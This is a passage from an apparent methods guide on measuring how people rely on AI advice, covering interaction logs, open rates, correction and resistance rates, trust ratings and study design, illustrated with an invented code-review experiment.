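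| Time with version B | Accuracy | Use of the explanation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Higher | Opened in most cases, long enough to read | Care |
| Longer | Same or lower | Opened and closed repeatedly | Confusion |
| Shorter | Same or higher, even when the adviser is wrong | Opened briefly, but long enough to read | Fluency |
| Shorter | Lower when the adviser is wrong | Rarely opened, or too briefly to read | Blind acceptance |

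These patterns are only a guide, since a careful reviewer can still misjudge a hard case. Overall accuracy is also not enough to tell fluency from blind acceptance. The adviser is right in 9 of 12 cases, so a reviewer who accepts everything will also be right in 9. Researchers have to look separately at the three cases where the adviser is wrong.

Researchers can split times in the same way. Suppose one reviewer spends an average of 45 seconds when the adviser is right and 75 seconds when it is wrong, while another spends 30 seconds on both. The first reviewer seems to notice something odd about the wrong advice, and the second shows no sign of it. But the adviser may be wrong on the hardest cases, which take longer anyway. To allow for this, researchers should show the same cases to half the reviewers with version A and to the other half with version B, and then compare the times.

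In the experiments with alien meals and medicines, each new concept that an explanation introduced added about six seconds to people's response time but had no clear effect on their accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which may be why they took longer instead of making more mistakes. Participants also rated explanations with more new concepts as harder to use when asked straight after each question, so in this case self-report was consistent with the logged times.

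People were about 8 seconds faster with meals, and 13 seconds faster with medicines, when the explanation spelled out each concept every time than when it defined the concept separately and then referred to it by name. This also contradicted the researchers' prediction. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan.

### Opens, dwell time and repeat use

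The open rate is the share of cases with an available explanation in which a person opened it at least once. Dwell time is how long the explanation stayed open, minus idle time. Repeat use can mean reopening the same explanation or opening explanations again in later cases, so researchers should specify which they count.

In the log above, the reviewer opened the explanation twice, for 15 seconds and then for 6, which gives a dwell time of 21 seconds. If they had left it open when they switched windows, the raw dwell time would have been at least 240 seconds longer.

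Reading speed gives a rough check on whether people could have read an explanation in the time it was open. Kovanović and colleagues cite research that treats anything faster than 6.5 words per second as skimming. At that speed, a 60-word explanation takes about nine seconds. A reviewer who closes it after two seconds has not read it all, but keeping it open for 20 seconds does not show that a reviewer read it.

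Eye tracking can help with the second case. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes a study of a tutoring system that showed one group the first page of an explanation automatically, while a control group had to open it. A log of page openings could not measure the first group's interest in that page, so the researchers measured how long people looked at it. The first group paid about as much attention to the page as people in the control group who had chosen to open it, and went on to open more of the later pages. But the comparison of overall attention included only 30 people, after the researchers removed three because of lost eye-tracking data and three as outliers.

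Automatic display also limits what a log can record outside the lab. In *CAIA in Practice* (2026), counsellors used an AI tool while answering messages from people seeking help online. The software recorded 1,128 panel openings, but it could not record the use of AI-generated subject lines because these appeared automatically. On average, the panel of suggested methods and the panel of hypotheses about the case were each open for more than 20% of the time spent on a thread. Counsellors probably spent less time than this reading each panel, since they may have left it open while reading or writing something else.

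Dividing the 1,128 openings by the tool's 1,257 AI outputs would not give an open rate, because the openings also cover two standard tools without AI and a counsellor could open the same panel several times. Calculating one requires a log that links each opening to a particular output.

Repeated use of an explanation is as ambiguous a measure as time. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, usage logs did not correlate with understanding or mental effort. Some people hovered over parts of the screen out of curiosity and others out of confusion, and both produced the same counts. A low hover count also did not mean that someone had ignored all the explanations, because some participants skipped the details they could hover over but went back to a page of general explanations when unsure.

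The order of events can make repeat use easier to interpret. In the invented log, the reviewer reopened the explanation and changed the answer 18 seconds later, so the second reading may have prompted the change. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) applies this idea to a news app that gave reasons for recommending articles. The researchers counted how often people opened an article within two minutes of seeing a reason, which might mean the reason had persuaded them. They also counted how often people looked at a reason within 20 minutes of reading an article, which might mean they wondered why the app had chosen it.

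Such time windows also pick up coincidences, because people browsing a news app often open another article within two minutes anyway. Researchers need to know how often this happens when nobody has looked at a reason. Comparing people who look at reasons with people who don't still gives weak evidence, since the first group may just be more active. Randomly assigning who can see reasons would give a fairer comparison.

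### How often people open explanations and sources

Open rates can be high in studies where people have come to try out a system. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 people used a tutoring system that could explain its hints. On average, they opened an explanation for about three quarters of the hints they received, but the rate varied widely between people.

*XNLI* (2023) describes a similar study of a tool that turns plain-language questions into charts and shows how it interpreted each question. Participants looked at the explanation about as often for results they had expected (125 of 149, or 84%) as for results they had not (79 of 95, or 83%). But they used it to adjust the system's interpretation more often for unexpected results (around 40%) than for expected ones (30%). A log that recorded only whether participants opened the explanation would not show this difference.

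People seem to open explanations less often in everyday use. In each of the two groups, users of the news app who looked at any reasons looked at fewer than two on average. The average for all users was even lower, because this figure leaves out everyone who never looked.

People can use links to sources to check an AI answer, although links are not quite explanations. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from March 2025 that 900 US adults agreed to share. Their searches included 12,593 that produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none. This difference does not prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google showed summaries more often for long searches and questions.

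These figures also depend on coding rules. Pew Research Center inferred each click from the next address a person visited. It recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so it could miss clicks on others, but when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, it counted a click on that link as a click in the summary. It counted a browsing session as over when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, even if they might only have answered a text message. The researchers reran the searches in April, and some summaries may have changed by then. The 1% click rate would probably still be low without these problems, but the five-second rule could easily affect the finding that people ended their session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%).

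Low open rates don't necessarily mean that an explanation is useless. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), people discussed a page that recorded every change an AI system had made to settings such as temperature. Two of them said they would mainly use the page if something went wrong. Such a page may go unread for months while the system works well and still be valuable when the system fails. In the code-review study, researchers could compare open rates for right and wrong advice to see whether reviewers turn to explanations when they need them.

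Chatbot conversations are another source of data on how often people check AI answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that the user could check, and the user's message responded to it. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these pairs, and the researchers classified the rest as accepting the answer.

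The 28.7% is much higher than the 1% for links in Google's summaries, but the two figures measure different things. Asking "Are you sure?" in a conversation takes little effort, and the 28.7% includes people who corrected the chatbot without asking for evidence. It also leaves out people who read an answer and never replied. Users rarely had a source to open, since only about 1.3% of the answers contained a web address in the saved records.

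The 28.7% figure is also not an estimate of how often people verify answers. The records contain no clicks on sources or browsing outside the conversation, so a user who confirmed an answer elsewhere and then moved on counts as accepting it. A user who only asks the chatbot whether it is sure counts as checking, although the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake. The data include only conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute, and a language model classified the messages. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases it had missed.

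Checking was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. A user who had just asked for evidence did so again in the next message 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a user who had just accepted an answer. Biswas and Lin shuffled the messages within each conversation to test whether their order mattered. Most of the gap remained, so it came mainly from differences between conversations.

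A few people may also account for most of the explanation openings. Suppose 4 of the 40 code reviewers open the explanation in all 12 cases with version B and the other 36 open it once. The overall open rate is 84 of 480, or 17.5%, but the typical reviewer opens the explanation in about 8% of cases. Researchers should therefore calculate a rate for each person and report how the rates vary. Reporting open rates by case number also helps, because people may open explanations in the first few cases just to see what they look like.

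### Tasks that never reach the log

Logs also miss work that people choose not to do. METR had this problem when it tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer AI tools. The new experiment had 57 developers, who again proposed their own tasks, more than 800 in total, before the researchers assigned AI at random. In February 2026, METR announced that it was redesigning the study.

The results suggested that AI now saved time, but the estimates were imprecise. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

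METR believes the true time savings were probably larger. When it surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Suppose a developer has three tasks that take 4 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 32 hours to 14, a saving of 56%. If the developer submits only the three 4-hour tasks, the experiment will find no saving, even if every recorded time is correct.

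Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks would have taken the longest, leaving them out made working without AI look faster than it was.

The recorded times had problems too. Some developers did unrelated work while AI agents worked on a task by themselves, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends 30 of them on something else, the task has taken 40 minutes from start to finish but only 10 minutes of the developer's time. The first figure matters to someone waiting for the result, and the second to someone paying for the developer's work. Researchers should decide which they want and, if possible, record both.

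METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might make developers more willing to follow the rules. Fixed tasks would prevent them from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their normal work. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect a difference.

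The code-review study uses fixed cases, so reviewers cannot hold back cases they would rather not do with version A. They can still skip cases or drop out, and the software should record skips and dropouts for each version. If the adviser takes time to produce its explanations, the log should also separate waiting time from reading time.

### When people know that they are being recorded

People may behave differently when they know that software is recording them, an effect called reactivity. A code reviewer who wants to look thorough might open every explanation and leave it on the screen for ten seconds. Version A has no explanations to open, so this habit would make version B look slower and its explanations more popular than they are. The wish to look good can therefore still distort log data, although keeping up an act through 24 cases is harder than ticking a flattering answer.

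Recording does not stop people from getting distracted. Kovanović and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 58 students worked for three hours in front of cameras and an eye tracker. They were distracted an average of 35 times, for a total of 25 minutes. The study had no unobserved comparison group, so the students might have been distracted more at home.

Practice cases give participants time to get used to the software, and researchers can leave these cases out of the analysis. It also helps to describe the recording accurately without drawing attention to the main measure. Participants know what they are agreeing to if they read "The software records your clicks, your answers and when you leave the window", whereas "We want to see how often you read the explanations" gives them a reason to read more. If the open rate falls steadily over the session, reactivity may be wearing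 off, or participants may be getting less curious about something new.

As with ratings, participants should know who will see the data and how long the researchers will keep it. This is especially important at work, where a list of review times looks like a performance record. Employees may find it hard to refuse if their manager can see who took part. The software should collect no more than the measures require. To subtract idle time, for example, it needs to record that the study window went out of focus, but not which website or message the reviewer was looking at.

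In *CAIA in Practice*, three of the 34 counsellors declined to have their browser use tracked, so the behavioural analysis covered the other 31. This is better than excluding people who refuse, because they can still take part in the rest of the study. But those who refuse may use the system differently, so researchers should report how many there were and how much they could have changed the result. Suppose 36 of the 40 code reviewers agree to logging and open the explanation in 70% of cases on average. If the other four never opened it, the average for all 40 would be 63%, and if they always opened it, the average would be 73%.

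## Scoring reliance from logged decisions

An interaction log also records people's decisions, which researchers can use to calculate how much the advice influenced them. Final decisions alone are not enough, because a code reviewer who approves a change that the adviser recommended approving may have followed the advice or reached the same verdict independently.

### First answer, advice, final answer

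The usual solution is to log the person's initial answer, then the advice, then the person's final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as the judge. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a second prediction and confidence rating. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequence like this.

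In the invented log in the previous section, the case and the advice appeared together. The code-review software would instead need to show the proposed change, save the reviewer's first verdict, and only then reveal the advice and, in version B, the explanation.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple scores for decisions with a fixed set of options:

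agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

The agreement rate doesn't require first answers, but it includes agreement by coincidence. If the reviewers' first answers match the advice in 280 of the 480 cases, they would have an agreement rate of 58% even if they ignored the adviser completely. The switch rate excludes those 280 cases.

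When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a reviewer estimates that a fault will take 100 minutes to repair, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the reviewer kept the original estimate, 1 means they adopted the advice, and a negative value means they moved their estimate away from the advice. Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in their appendix, which would give 1.33 here.

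The score is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. A reviewer who starts at 138 and ends at 145 after advice of 140 scores 3.5. Capping values at −1 and 1 stops such cases from dominating the average. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, so two versions of an explanation interface are easier to compare if they give the same advice on the same cases.

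None of these scores accounts for whether the advice was right. If the repair takes 105 minutes, moving the estimate from 100 to 130 made it less accurate.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, score responses to right and wrong advice separately. They leave out cases where the advice confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. Their terms are "relative AI reliance" (RAIR) and "relative self-reliance" (RSR). The names "correction rate" and "resistance rate" are easier to remember:

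correction rate (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice

resistance rate (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice

In the code-review study, suppose each version has 120 cases in which the advice is right and the reviewer's first answer is wrong, and 80 in which the advice is wrong and the first answer is right. In the other 280 cases, the advice matches the first answer and the reviewer keeps it. Both are right in 240 of these and wrong in 40.

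| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 60 of 120 | 90 of 120 |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 60 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Correction rate | 50% | 75% |
| Resistance rate | 75% | 50% |
| Switch rate | 40% | 65% |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 75% | 77% |

The explanations in version B led reviewers to correct 30 more mistakes but also to give up 20 more right answers, a net gain of only 10 right decisions out of 480. Measuring agreement alone would make version B look more successful than this.

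In this example, version B is more accurate than version A only if the adviser is right more than two thirds of the time. When the advice is right, reviewers start out wrong in a third of cases, so raising the correction rate by 25 points adds about 8 right decisions per 100 cases with right advice. When the advice is wrong, reviewers start out right in two thirds of cases, so the 25-point fall in resistance removes about 17 right decisions per 100 cases with wrong advice. If the adviser were right half the time and reviewers behaved the same way, version B would be about 4 points less accurate than version A.

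Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate overall when a person with AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The reviewers' first answers are right 67% of the time and the adviser is right 75% of the time, so reviewers with the adviser must exceed 75%. Version B passes this test and version A just fails. Yet with version B, reviewers abandon half of their correct first answers when the adviser disagrees. Schemmer and colleagues accept that different levels of the two rates may suit different tasks, and a team that reviews payment software might reasonably prefer version A.

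Studies define "over-reliance" differently, so readers also need to check the definition. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, divide the number of switches to wrong advice by the number of cases where wrong advice contradicted the first answer, which gives 40/80 = 50% for version B. Raees and Papangelis divide by all cases of initial disagreement, which gives 40/200 = 20% for the same decisions.

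### How explanations affect the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their rates on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the task that Lai and Tan had used. Everyone answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again, earning a 12-cent bonus for each correct decision. One group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict.

The correction rate was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). The resistance rate was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, which was not a significant difference. Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed a change in behaviour.

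Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting did not simply make people follow more advice, since that would have lowered resistance too. But the test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in resistance from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so resistance could have fallen by as much as correction rose.

Other experiments resemble the invented study more closely. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples gave a higher correction rate than explanations showing only the weight of each input. But they also gave a lower resistance rate than no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence interval).

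In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, the study did not detect a difference between their effects on how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, people can make more appropriate decisions simply by following advice more often.

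### Trust and reliance among doctors

Researchers can also use both rates to test which kind of reliance goes with trust. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists who averaged about 15 years of experience. The dermatologists rated each of 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The AI was wrong on 5 images, and participants knew that it was about 80% accurate. They also rated their trust in it on five items.

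The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. They corrected 139 of 1,384 wrong first answers (10%) when the AI's advice was right, and kept 487 of 569 right first answers (86%) when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, although the AI was right on 79% of the images.

An agreement rate would have hidden how rarely the dermatologists switched to the AI's answer. In the published counts, their final answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong in 67% of cases, mostly because this was already true of their initial answer. When their initial answer differed from the advice, they switched only 11% of the time.

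The cut-offs on the slider may understate how much the dermatologists followed the advice. Answers from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so someone who moved from 20 to 60 after correct advice of 80 was not scored as having corrected the answer, even though the weight of advice was 0.67.

Trust explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted correct advice more often (a higher correction rate) and rejected wrong advice less often (a lower resistance rate). Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variance in these two rates, but their test statistics imply about 5.9% and 4.4%, so the printed figures seem to be unsquared correlations.

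These results do not show that trust caused the reliance, because participants rated their trust after using the AI system. The link with resistance may also be stronger than it looks, because each dermatologist had only about 2.6 chances to resist wrong advice, which makes individual rates very noisy.

Self-rated reliance may predict behaviour better than self-rated trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system explained 18% of the variance in how often they followed its advice, but only 7% of the variance in how often they used its explanations.

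Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust during the task instead of after it. On each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Each rating therefore came before the next decision. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when trust was low and 40% otherwise. As among the dermatologists, higher trust went with more reliance on both right and wrong advice.

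In Srinivasan and Thomason's three set-ups, one with doctors and two with lay people answering science questions, trust correlated with the switch rate at 0.80 to 0.95. These figures are not comparable with the dermatologists' 0.24 because they pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust and correlated the pooled rates, which averages out most of the noise in individual behaviour. People who always gave low ratings also made many of the low-trust decisions, so part of the correlation may come from differences between people rather than changes in anyone's trust.

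### Studies without a first answer or a final decision

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured reliance without first answers. They randomly assigned 236 online workers to four groups, who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanations, and another saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's estimate. The other two got counterfactuals, which described how the house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a living area of 90 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 85 to 95.

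Participants first made 20 estimates of house prices with the AI's prediction and explanation on the screen. In the next 20 trials, they guessed both the real price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. In the last 30, they saw only the house and chose whether to estimate its price themselves or let the AI do it. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

The interval group let the AI make the estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all ten features of the house. When the researchers hid three features, every group chose the AI most of the time and the groups did not differ significantly. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect on this choice. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, although they describe interval counterfactuals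 as superior.

The study shows that participants relied more on the AI, but not whether that reliance was appropriate. Participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves, so handing over more often may have been sensible. But they gave no estimates for the houses they handed to the AI, so the researchers cannot tell whether the participants would have done better. The researchers also did not vary the AI's accuracy. If participants gave an estimate on every trial and then chose whether their own or the AI's should count, researchers could compare the two directly.

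*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the skin-cancer study, relied wholly on self-report, so it has no decisions to score. Its 418 participants, a representative sample of UK adults, each saw 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers introduced the system in one of five ways: with no examples, confident predictions, uncertain predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a warning that small changes such as rotating the image could alter the result. They also used five sets of cases, on which the AI's performance varied.

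The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, and the introduction explained about another 3%. The researchers suggest that participants noticed how well the AI performed on their cases. But part of the effect may be arithmetic. If everyone rated every prediction 70, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and off by 10 points on a set where it was right 80% of the time. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

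The study found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But the statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results, and participants were not told the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, which suggests that participants hardly distinguished between them. To study reliance with the same materials, researchers could ask participants whether they would send each patient to a doctor, before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

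### What can distort the scores

Asking participants for a first answer makes reliance measurable, but it can also change how they rely on advice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that people over-rely less when they have to commit to their own judgement first. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that people have less reason to engage with a question when the advice appears alongside it, which can make over-reliance artificially high.

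Which design is more realistic depends on the tool. If code reviewers will normally see the advice as soon as they open a case, a study that asks for their answers before showing it will probably overestimate their resistance to wrong advice. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning some reviewers to see the advice immediately and comparing how often each group's final verdict is wrong when the adviser is wrong.

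Leaving out cases of initial agreement avoids counting coincidental agreement as reliance and loses little information. In the dermatologist study, only 9 of about 3,400 answers changed between right and wrong when the first answer and the advice had both been right or both wrong. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it contradicted them, which saved time. But they learned that advice always meant disagreement, so when none appeared, they knew that the AI agreed.

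In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) had the AI always recommend the option that the participant had not chosen, so each of the 462 participants faced disagreement on all six choices. Participants switched more often when the AI acknowledged their point of view in a personal way than when it was neutral, both from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. Mizrak and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback of this design, which is that the advice was right exactly when the participant was wrong. The most capable participants therefore received the worst advice, and the study could not test whether people respond to an AI's accuracy.

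Most participants get few chances to resist wrong advice. In the code-review study, each version has 80 cases in which a correct first answer is followed by wrong advice. That is two per reviewer, so a typical reviewer can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. To get more usable cases, Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%. But people who notice the errors may rely on the AI less than they would in practice. A pilot study can identify cases that the adviser gets wrong and most reviewers get right, which are useful because resistance can't be measured when a reviewer already agrees with the wrong verdict. The resulting rate applies only to cases of that kind, not to everything the adviser gets wrong.

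Low stakes are another problem. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people accept wrong advice less often when a correct answer is worth more effort, as it is for an email to their boss compared with a judgement about the mood of a tweet. A bonus of a few cents for each correct decision helps, but it is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient or a payment system. Recruiting professionals does not solve this by itself, because the dermatologists were also judging images without a patient to treat.

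*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may also follow advice to save effort, even if they have reservations about the system. In a study that asks for an answer before and after the advice, someone in a hurry can enter anything first and then copy the advice. This produces a high correction rate and a low resistance rate, just as strong trust would. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* removes much of the incentive to do this by paying for correct answers both before and after the advice. If the log shows that a reviewer gave a first answer after three seconds, switched as soon as the advice appeared and never opened the explanation, they were probably saving time, whatever trust rating they gave.

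## Running and analysing a study that uses both kinds of measure

A study that collects both ratings and logs can help identify reviewers who copy advice to save time, but researchers need to decide beforehand what each measure is for. Otherwise they can report whichever measure favours their design.

### From claims to a primary outcome

A good start is to write down each claim and the measure that could disprove it. For the code-review study, the list might look like this:

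| Claim about version B | Measure that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers make more correct decisions | Share of final verdicts that are correct |
| Reviewers catch more of the adviser's mistakes | Resistance rate |
| Reviewers work faster | Time on task |
| Reviewers trust the adviser more | Trust questionnaire |
| Reviewers are more satisfied | Satisfaction rating |

Ratings cannot refute the first three claims, and logs cannot refute the last two.

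A non-significant result does not refute a claim, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Researchers therefore have to state the smallest gain worth having. Suppose a team thinks explanations are worth building only if they raise accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3 points would then refute the claim that explanations help enough to be worth building, while an interval from −4 to 8 points would leave it open.

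The main conclusion should rest on one primary outcome. If a study tests five unrelated measures and the explanations affect none of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. For code review, the share of correct final verdicts is a sensible choice because it counts both the mistakes that advice corrects and the ones it causes. This share is informative only if the adviser is about as accurate in the study as in everyday use. The correction and resistance rates can help explain the result.

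The sample has to be large enough for the noisier measure, which is usually the behavioural one. If reviewers are right about 76% of the time, luck alone gives the difference between a reviewer's two accuracy scores a standard deviation of about 17 points, because each score comes from only 12 decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a within-subjects study, the approximate number of people is:

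n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the individual differences / difference to detect)²

Detecting a 5-point gain in accuracy would take about 95 reviewers, while 48 are enough to detect a 0.3-point change in trust on a five-point scale. The second estimate assumes that trust ratings vary as much as they did in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), where 34 people rated three versions of a review assistant. The study's test statistics imply that individual changes in trust between the two versions with explanations had a standard deviation of about 0.74.

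A team that planned its sample around the trust questionnaire would therefore recruit about half the reviewers it needs. With 40 reviewers, the team could reliably detect a change of about 8 points in accuracy or 21 points in the resistance rate. Doubling the cases to 24 per version would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 95 to about 48, though tired reviewers may get careless.

### When to ask

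The software should log the whole session. General ratings of trust, efficiency and satisfaction can wait until the reviewer has finished all 12 cases with a version, because a question in the middle of the task may change what reviewers do next. In a within-subjects study, reviewers still give their first ratings before they use the second version, so half of them should start with each version.

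The evidence that trust questions change behaviour is weak so far. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 149 people who classified patterns with an AI's help. They varied the timing and length of a trust questionnaire, and neither affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. But a comparison between two halves of that sample could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.46 standard deviations.

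Srinivasan and Thomason also compared people who rated their trust after every problem with people who never did. The first group switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements and the second in 49.9%. The groups accepted wrong advice in 34.8% and 37.2% of the relevant cases, respectively. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, but they are small.

Questions about confidence may be riskier. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, found that confidence ratings can change how well people perform, apparently because of the word "confident". An irrelevant question containing the word also had an effect, and rewording the confidence question to leave it out removed the effect. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* notes that other studies have produced conflicting results on whether the problem exists. A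 study could easily avoid the word by asking reviewers, "What is the chance that your verdict is correct?"

A single trust rating at the end of a study cannot show how trust changed along the way, and it may not match earlier ratings. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people's average trust ratings while working with an AI did not correlate with their scores on a longer trust questionnaire afterwards (r = −0.11). Judging by the p-value, the sample was only about 30 people, and the two instruments differed, so timing may not be the cause of the mismatch.

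In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers and found 13 studies that asked participants about their trust after every trial and 6 that asked after every block of trials. Asking after each block is a reasonable compromise when a study is about changes in trust. Researchers can omit the questions for a random subset of participants to check whether asking affects the results.

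### Interviews about logged moments

Interviews should come last, since talking about the adviser could change the ratings. The log makes the interviews more useful because the interviewer can show reviewers particular moments from their own session instead of asking for general impressions. For each reviewer, a rule fixed in advance could select one case where they switched to wrong advice, one where they resisted it, and one where they reopened the explanation. Without such a rule, the interviewer may pick moments that fit a favourite theory.

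This resembles the critical incident technique, in which people describe specific events that built or damaged their trust. Vereschak and colleagues recommend it for studying how trust develops, although none of the papers they reviewed had used it. They also found that only 5 of the 29 papers with interviews gave examples of their questions. Interviews are hard to judge or repeat without such examples.

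People often give plausible but wrong reasons for their choices, as the stockings experiment showed, so "What were you looking at here?" is a safer question than "Why did you change your mind?". The interviewer should wait until the reviewer has described the moment before revealing whether the verdict was right, because otherwise the reviewer may start defending a mistake.

### Participants who answer with AI

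Some participants may get a chatbot to review the code or write their answers, and an AI agent could complete a whole online session by itself. If a chatbot chooses the verdicts, the log records how often the chatbot agrees with the adviser, rather than how often the participant does, and if it also fills in the questionnaire, the ratings don't measure the participant's trust either.

Logs can reveal some of this by recording pasted text, time outside the study window, and answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the case. Srinivasan and Thomason kept the buttons for the first answer inactive for ten seconds and showed a warning whenever participants changed browser tabs. But a log cannot show that someone photographed the screen or retyped a chatbot's answer from another computer. An agent that controls the browser and types at a human pace may also leave a normal-looking log.

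Suspicious signs also have innocent causes, such as a participant running the code in another window or pasting a sentence from their own notes. Even if a check is fairly good, most of the people it flags may be honest. Suppose 10 of 200 participants use AI, and a check flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. It will flag 8 people who used AI and 19 who did not, so fewer than a third of the flagged participants broke the rules.

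Supervising some of the sessions, in person or by video, gives a better comparison. If unsupervised reviewers are much more accurate on similar cases, outside help is one possible reason. Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they used AI and promise that the answer will not affect their pay, though some who used it will probably still deny it. Researchers should write down the rules for excluding participants before anyone sees the results, and report the results both with and without the excluded people.

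### Separating people, cases and changes in trust

The simplest analysis gives each reviewer one accuracy score per version and compares the averages. This allows for differences between reviewers but ignores differences between cases. If one case misleads almost everyone, it can produce 40 wrong verdicts that look like 40 separate pieces of evidence. A mixed-effects model takes both into account:

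log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + version effect + reviewer effect + case effect

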